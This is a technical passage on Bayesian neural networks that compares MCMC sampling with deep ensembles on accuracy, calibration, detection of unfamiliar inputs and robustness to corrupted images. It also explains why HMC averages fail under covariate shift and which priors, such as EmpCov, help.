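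The wide prior and the stuck chain both produce a gap of 0.50, so we can't tell which fault is present from these two scores. Comparing the average with individual draws on held-out data helps. With the wide prior, a single draw has an expected loss of 2.40, compared with 1.76 for the average, while with the stuck chain a single draw is exactly as good as the average. Real chains spread out a little around their starting points, so the contrast will be less sharp. If averaging brings almost no improvement in a large network trained on few examples, it is worth reviewing the convergence checks.

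More training data reduce the harm from a poor prior but do not correct a wrong likelihood. If the likelihood is wrong, the posterior narrows around the best weights the model allows as the training set grows, and its predictions can become what Fisher and Marzouk call "confidently wrong". Training and test loss may then be almost equal while both stay well above the loss of a better model, so a small gap between them at large n does not prove that the model is good.

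### Why we should keep a validation set

The posterior can determine the prior's scales without a validation set, but Neal calls holding out some data "prudent". In his experiments, he set aside 751 of 3,751 molecules and 5,000 of 50,000 photographs.

The last column of the fault table shows a reason to use held-out data, which do not depend on the model's assumptions or on the chain. The estimate from the training data is close when the model is right or only the prior is wrong. It is far too low when the noise level is wrong or the chain is stuck, because both faults make the sampled weights agree too closely, which makes V too small. The formula holds for large n, so a single example is a harsh test, but a network with more weights than examples is not in the large-n regime either.

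Holding out examples makes the training set smaller. Holding out a fifth of them would raise the excess loss λ/n by a quarter, if Watanabe's law applied. The held-out score also has random error. If the log losses of individual molecules have a standard deviation of 0.5, their mean over 751 molecules has a standard error of 0.018, which is too large to distinguish two priors whose losses differ by 0.01.

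We should compute the validation score for the average over all the sampled networks, since that is the prediction we intend to use. If we plot scores only for individual networks, a sound posterior could look overfitted. If we try many priors, temperatures or step sizes and keep the one with the best validation score, that score will overstate how well it predicts, so we need a separate test set to measure this.

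## What the average gains and where it fails in tests

To find out what averaging gains, we compare the sampled average with a single trained network and with a deep ensemble. All three should have the same architecture and training data, because a better architecture or more data can easily make a bigger difference than averaging does.

The sampled networks and the ensemble should also get about the same amount of computing. If sampling a chain takes half as much computation as training a network, eight chains that start from trained networks use as much as twelve training runs, so they should be compared with an ensemble of twelve networks. This count leaves out prediction, which takes 800 network evaluations per input for eight chains with 100 draws each and twelve for the ensemble.

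A fair comparison reports accuracy, log predictive density and calibration together, because each can mislead on its own. To measure calibration, we group the predictions by confidence and find the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. A classifier that always assigns a probability of 10 per cent to each of ten equally common classes has a calibration error of zero, even though it does no better than chance.

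Accuracy and log predictive density can also rank methods differently. In 2026, Sommer, Diao and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10, using an 18-layer ResNet with 11.2 million weights. A single trained network had an accuracy of 85.4 per cent and a log predictive density of −0.439. A Laplace approximation was more accurate, at 89.2 per cent, but its log predictive density was slightly worse, at −0.453. IVON, a variational method, was also more accurate than the single network, at 87.4 per cent, but its log predictive density was much worse, at −1.616.

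### The 2021 HMC study

The 2021 study by Izmailov and colleagues is still the natural reference, because its chains used full gradients and an acceptance test. On CIFAR-10, they compared HMC with one trained network, an ensemble of 50, a mean-field approximation and several mini-batch samplers. All the methods used the same 20-layer ResNet and the same 40,960 photographs, and the team tuned the main settings of each method on validation data. These are some of the results, averaged over three runs of each method:

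| Method | Passes over the data | Networks averaged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 500 | 1 | 83.4% |
| Mean-field approximation | 800 | 50 | 86.5% |
| Deep ensemble | 25,000 | 50 | 88.5% |
| SGLD, one chain | 10,000 | 900 | 89.3% |
| Stochastic gradient HMC, cyclical steps | 10,000 | 180 | 89.6% |
| HMC, one chain | 20 million | 240 | 89.6% |

One HMC chain was 6.2 percentage points more accurate than the single network. The ensemble achieved about four fifths of that gain with roughly 1/800 of the computation. HMC's 1.2-point lead over the ensemble is therefore little help in choosing between the methods for a fixed amount of computation.

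The mini-batch samplers are better evidence for sampling. They made fewer passes over the data than the ensemble, and the two in the table still beat it by 0.8 and 1.1 points. But they had an advantage at prediction time because they averaged many more networks.

HMC also led on CIFAR-100 and on the IMDB film reviews, but the ensemble and the mean-field approximation were the best calibrated methods on CIFAR-10. The single network was very overconfident there, and all the other methods were somewhat underconfident.

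The study also included five small regression problems, with a network of 50 hidden units and 20 random splits of each data set. HMC usually matched or beat the other methods. On the Boston housing data, two methods that need less computation had a slightly lower squared error, but HMC had a much better log predictive density.

None of the image classifiers used data augmentation, which most practitioners would use. In the tests of the cold posterior effect, a similar network with augmentation and a temperature of 0.1 reached 91.1 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than any method in the table. The HMC study therefore compares methods on a fixed model and data set, and does not measure the best accuracy each can reach in practice.

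### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests use samplers that start from trained networks, which brings the computation much closer to what is practical. With the MILE sampler, Sommer and colleagues (2025) reached an accuracy of 0.925 on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, compared with 0.890 for one network and 0.918 for an ensemble. The ensemble alone therefore achieved most of the improvement over the single network. On one IMDB model, sampling brought no gain.

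The gain on Fashion-MNIST also depends on the sampler. In 2026, Sommer, Diao and colleagues ran four mini-batch samplers on a network with 62,000 weights. The samplers' accuracy ranged from 0.3 points below the ensemble's to 0.8 points above.

On CIFAR-10, the pSMILE sampler with eight chains scored 0.91, and an ensemble of eight networks scored 0.90. The log predictive density was −0.260 for pSMILE, better than the ensemble's −0.303. Cyclical SGLD did as well as pSMILE on both measures.

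They also trained a vision transformer with 22 million weights on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs. Four pSMILE chains had an accuracy of 77.3 per cent, compared with 76.9 per cent for an ensemble of four trained networks. The log predictive density improved much more, from −0.986 for the ensemble to −0.771 for pSMILE. The pSMILE figures are for the best of four step sizes. With the largest step size, pSMILE had an accuracy of only 70.2 per cent and a lower log predictive density than the ensemble.

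Sommer and Rügamer collected results of this kind to argue that sampling matches or beats training-based methods. One of their examples is a network with 73 million weights that Paulin and colleagues sampled. On CIFAR-10, sampling gave a log loss of 0.31, against 0.56 for stochastic weight averaging, and a calibration error of 0.005, against 0.014. But stochastic weight averaging produces a single network, so an ensemble might also have achieved part of this improvement.

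On the small regression problem about aircraft wing noise, an ensemble needed 35 networks to match the log predictive density of a single chain with 1,000 draws, and it took longer to run even with ten processor cores.

### How much comes from sampling and how much from ensembling

An average over several chains that start from different trained networks combines sampling within each chain with ensembling across the chains. The tests on CIFAR-10 by Sommer, Diao and colleagues let us separate the two:

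| | Accuracy | Log predictive density |
|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 85.41% | −0.439 |
| One sampled chain | 88.58% | −0.355 |
| Eight trained networks | 89.95% | −0.303 |
| Eight sampled chains | 91.35% | −0.260 |

Sampling around a single network adds 3.2 points of accuracy, but sampling around each network of an ensemble adds only 1.4, because sampling and ensembling both reduce the error that comes from relying on one network. If we average over the two orders in which we could add them, sampling accounts for 2.3 of the 5.9 points gained in accuracy and 0.064 of the 0.180 gained in log predictive density. Somewhat more than a third of the improvement therefore comes from sampling, and the rest from ensembling.

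Even this may overstate the benefit of sampling. Each chain ran for 15,000 steps with 512 photographs per step, which is about 150 passes over the data on top of the original training. The ensemble did not get this extra computation. Longer training might also have improved the single network. The Laplace approximation's accuracy of 89.2 per cent is some evidence of this, since putting a Gaussian around a trained network is unlikely to raise its accuracy by almost four points. The approximation started from a separately trained network, which was probably better than the one in the table.

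The results are similar for the small language model in the same paper, which predicts the next character of Shakespeare's plays in modern English. Its score is the perplexity, the exponential of the mean log loss. With a well-chosen step size, the perplexity was 5.04 for one network, 4.78 for one chain, 4.45 for four networks and 4.30 for four chains. Sampling accounts for about a quarter of the gain in log loss from one network to four chains.

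For large classifiers, it therefore makes sense to train several networks first and then sample around each one. But on the wing-noise problem, a single chain did as well as an ensemble of 35 trained networks. The spread within each mode, which an ensemble misses, seems to matter more in small regression problems.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained on ten classes has to assign every input to one of them, even a picture of something else. Ideally, its confidence is lower on such inputs, so we can pick them out. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that a random familiar input gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

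Izmailov and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and mixed in images from CIFAR-100 or from SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They compared HMC with the ensemble and with two specialised detectors, ODIN and the Mahalanobis method:

| Unfamiliar images | HMC | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| SVHN | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

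The MCMC average leads the ensemble by only 0.004 in AUC on CIFAR-100. With 10,000 images from each set, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.003, so this lead may be due to chance. The lead on SVHN is too large to be due to chance. But the specialised detectors did far better on SVHN and need only one trained network, so there is little reason to run MCMC just to detect unfamiliar images.

The test used only the confidence of the average, which mixes ambiguity in the image with disagreement between the sampled networks. Duffield and colleagues sampled part of Llama 3 and used the disagreement alone to tell English statements from Samoan ones. Sommer and Rügamer report that the AUC rose from 0.80 with conventional training to 0.95 with sampling.

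At the same time, the loss on English text worsened from 4.20 to 4.40. If this is the mean log loss per token, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the sampled model gave the correct tokens was about 18 per cent lower. A user who needs both good text and a warning about unfamiliar input would have to weigh one against the other, or use the sampled versions only for the warning.

The comparison was with a single trained model. Ten separately trained versions of the same layer would also have disagreed with one another, and their ensemble might have detected Samoan just as well. A single long chain gave no benefit in this experiment, which suggests that much of the gain came from having separate versions.

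### Corrupted photographs

The most serious failure in the 2021 study came with photographs that differed from the training data but still showed one of the ten classes. Izmailov and colleagues took the CIFAR-10 test photographs and applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five intensities. They trained every method on clean photographs only. The table gives the accuracy averaged over all corruptions and intensities, and the drop from the accuracy on clean photographs:

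| Method | Accuracy on corrupted photographs | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 71.0% | 12.4 |
| Mean-field approximation | 75.4% | 11.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 77.0% | 11.5 |
| SGLD, one chain | 78.8% | 10.5 |
| Stochastic gradient HMC, cyclical steps | 76.4% | 13.2 |
| HMC, one chain | 70.9% | 18.7 |

HMC, which had ranked first, now ranked last. It did worse than the ensemble throughout, and worse than a single trained network at high intensities. At the strongest pixelation, which reduces the photograph to coarse blocks, the HMC average classified 44 per cent of images correctly, compared with 69 per cent for the single network.

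Among the mini-batch samplers, the cyclical version agreed with HMC's predictions most often but lost more accuracy than plain SGLD. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that doing well on corrupted data may be a sign that an approximate Bayesian method approximates the posterior badly.

Izmailov was also lead author of *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), which found the same weakness in smaller networks sampled by HMC. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while the relation between input and target stays the same. The paper compared an average over 90 networks from one HMC chain with a single network and with an ensemble of ten.

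On handwritten digits with added fog or changed brightness, the HMC average of a convolutional network with a Laplace prior did no better than guessing, while the ensemble's accuracy stayed above 90 per cent. A convolutional network trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers was almost 20 percentage points less accurate with HMC than with either of the other methods. But HMC performed well when the digits were only rotated, shifted, sheared or rescaled.

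HMC's predicted probabilities also suffered on corrupted photographs. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, its log predictive density and calibration were better on average than the single network's, but much worse than the ensemble's when the corruption was severe. HMC therefore did not make up for its errors by being suitably uncertain about them.

### Weights that the training data never test

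In the images of handwritten digits, the pixels near the border are black, with value zero, in every training example. The first-layer weights on these pixels therefore keep their prior distribution however many training examples there are, as with the always-zero input in the linear model earlier. Each sampled network has random values for these weights, while weight decay sets them to zero in the MAP network. If noise makes the border pixels nonzero in a test image, they have no effect on the MAP network, but each sampled network multiplies them by its random weights.

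We can calculate the effect for one hidden unit with the output

max(0, x + u₁z₁ + u₂z₂ + …).

Suppose that the inputs z₁, z₂ and so on were zero throughout training, so that each of their weights still has its Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1. In a test image, x is 1 and m of the other inputs are also 1. The random terms then add up to a Gaussian with standard deviation √m, and the mean output over the posterior is

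Φ(1/√m) + √m φ(1/√m),

where Φ is the Gaussian cumulative distribution function and φ is the density.

| Inputs lit up, m | Output of the MAP network | Posterior average | Standard deviation across sampled networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 1 | 4.51 | 6.18 |

Averaging more networks would not help, because 4.51 is already the exact average. The error arises because the unit sets negative sums to zero and keeps positive ones, so the random terms do not cancel. If the unit output its sum unchanged, the average would be 1 in every row. Bayesian linear regression therefore does not have this problem.

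Inputs that are always zero are rare and easy to remove. But the same thing happens whenever some combination of inputs never varies. Suppose that two neighbouring pixels always have the same value in the training images. Their contribution to a hidden unit is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = ½(w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂) + ½(w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂).

The second term is zero in training, so the data do not constrain w₁ − w₂. With independent Gaussian priors of equal variance, this difference keeps its prior distribution, and it is zero in the MAP network. Noise makes neighbouring pixels differ, so the random difference in weights affects the output. Rotating an image mostly leaves neighbouring pixels similar, which fits the results for rotated digits. Convolutional layers have the same weakness, because each filter applies the same small set of weights to every patch of the image.

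Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested this explanation on handwritten digits. They examined the first-layer weights along the principal components of the training images, the independent directions in which the images differ. Along directions with almost no variation, the HMC weights had practically the same distribution as under the prior, and the MAP weights were near zero. The team then added noise to the test images. Noise along the 50 directions with the least variation hurt the HMC average but hardly affected the MAP network. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions with the most variation. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because it predicts which kind of noise should hurt the HMC average more than the MAP network.

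It also explains why a deep ensemble is more robust. Each member is roughly a MAP network, so averaging the members does not bring in the random weights. This robustness comes mainly from weight decay, because training without it leaves the unconstrained weights at their random starting values.

The proof that the posterior average is the best forecast assumes a correct prior, so the failure does not contradict it. Under the usual prior, a border pixel is as likely to matter as one in the middle, but in images of handwritten digits the middle pixels matter more.

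### Very small training sets

A small training set can leave many combinations of inputs constant by chance, even if they vary in the test data. This should cause the same problem without any corruption. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues trained a fully connected network on small numbers of handwritten digits to check:

| Training examples n | MAP network | HMC average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.4% | 53.4% |
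| 100 | 74.3% | 65.4% |
| 1,000 | 90.2% | 90.3% |

If the model were correct, choosing the most probable class under the average would give the highest expected accuracy, however many training examples there were. So if the chain sampled the posterior well, a deficit of 13 points with 50 examples suggests a poor prior. Neal's argument that a large Bayesian network can cope with little data depends on a sensible prior, and the default Gaussian prior was not good enough here.

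### Proposed remedies

The remedy that follows most directly from the explanation is to change the prior of the first layer. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose a Gaussian prior, called EmpCov, with the covariance matrix

αΣ + εI,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, α sets the scale and ε is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance s², the weights have a prior variance of αs² + ε. In a direction that never varies, this leaves only ε. With ε = 0.0001 in the example above, lighting up 100 inputs would give an average output of 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.1, instead of 4.51 and 6.18.

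The prior uses the training images but not their labels. It improved HMC's accuracy on most of the corruptions, for a fully connected network on handwritten digits and for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In both cases, HMC became competitive with the deep ensemble. But the HMC average still did worse than the MAP network on CIFAR-10 photographs with altered contrast, so unconstrained first-layer weights cannot fully explain the failures. Units in deeper layers that output zero for every training example also leave the weights after them unconstrained, and the new prior does not address those weights.

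The first prior also helped little with a convolutional network on handwritten digits. For that network, the team proposed a second prior, which restricts the sum of the weights in each filter. This prior targets corruptions such as fog that shift the brightness of a whole patch, and it improved the results substantially.

Heavier-tailed priors did not solve the problem. In the tests on handwritten digits, none of the standard priors tested, including Laplace and Student-t, matched the MAP network on all the corruptions, whatever the prior's scale.

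Lowering the temperature is a simpler option. With full tempering at T = 0.01, an unconstrained weight has a tenth of its usual standard deviation. In the example with 100 lit inputs, the average output would fall from 4.51 to 1.08. Izmailov and colleagues found that T = 0.001 made HMC about as robust to random noise on handwritten digits as ordinary training. In later tests at T = 0.01, cooling helped with some kinds of noise but made predictions worse on digits with stripes or changed brightness, and it hardly improved the average result across all corruptions.

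Chains that start from trained networks may be less vulnerable to corrupted images. If training used weight decay, the unconstrained weights start near zero, and a short chain may not have time to spread them out to the full width of the prior. The localised posterior of Paulin and colleagues deliberately limits them to a standard deviation of about 0.14 around the trained values. With 100 lit inputs, the average output would then be about 1.2. The 2026 image tests by Sommer, Diao and colleagues used ordinary test photographs, so they do not show whether the samplers have this advantage in practice. If the samplers do, a longer and more accurate run could make predictions on corrupted images worse.

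Neither robust training nor the EmpCov prior protects against misleading patterns in the training data. In one test, ten added pixels revealed the class of every training digit but not of the test digits. Using convolutional networks, the MAP network was 48.6 per cent accurate, the HMC average 64.3 per cent and the ensemble 73.0 per cent. With the EmpCov prior, the HMC average was 64.4 per cent accurate. The added pixels were among the inputs that varied most in training, so this prior allowed large weights on them.
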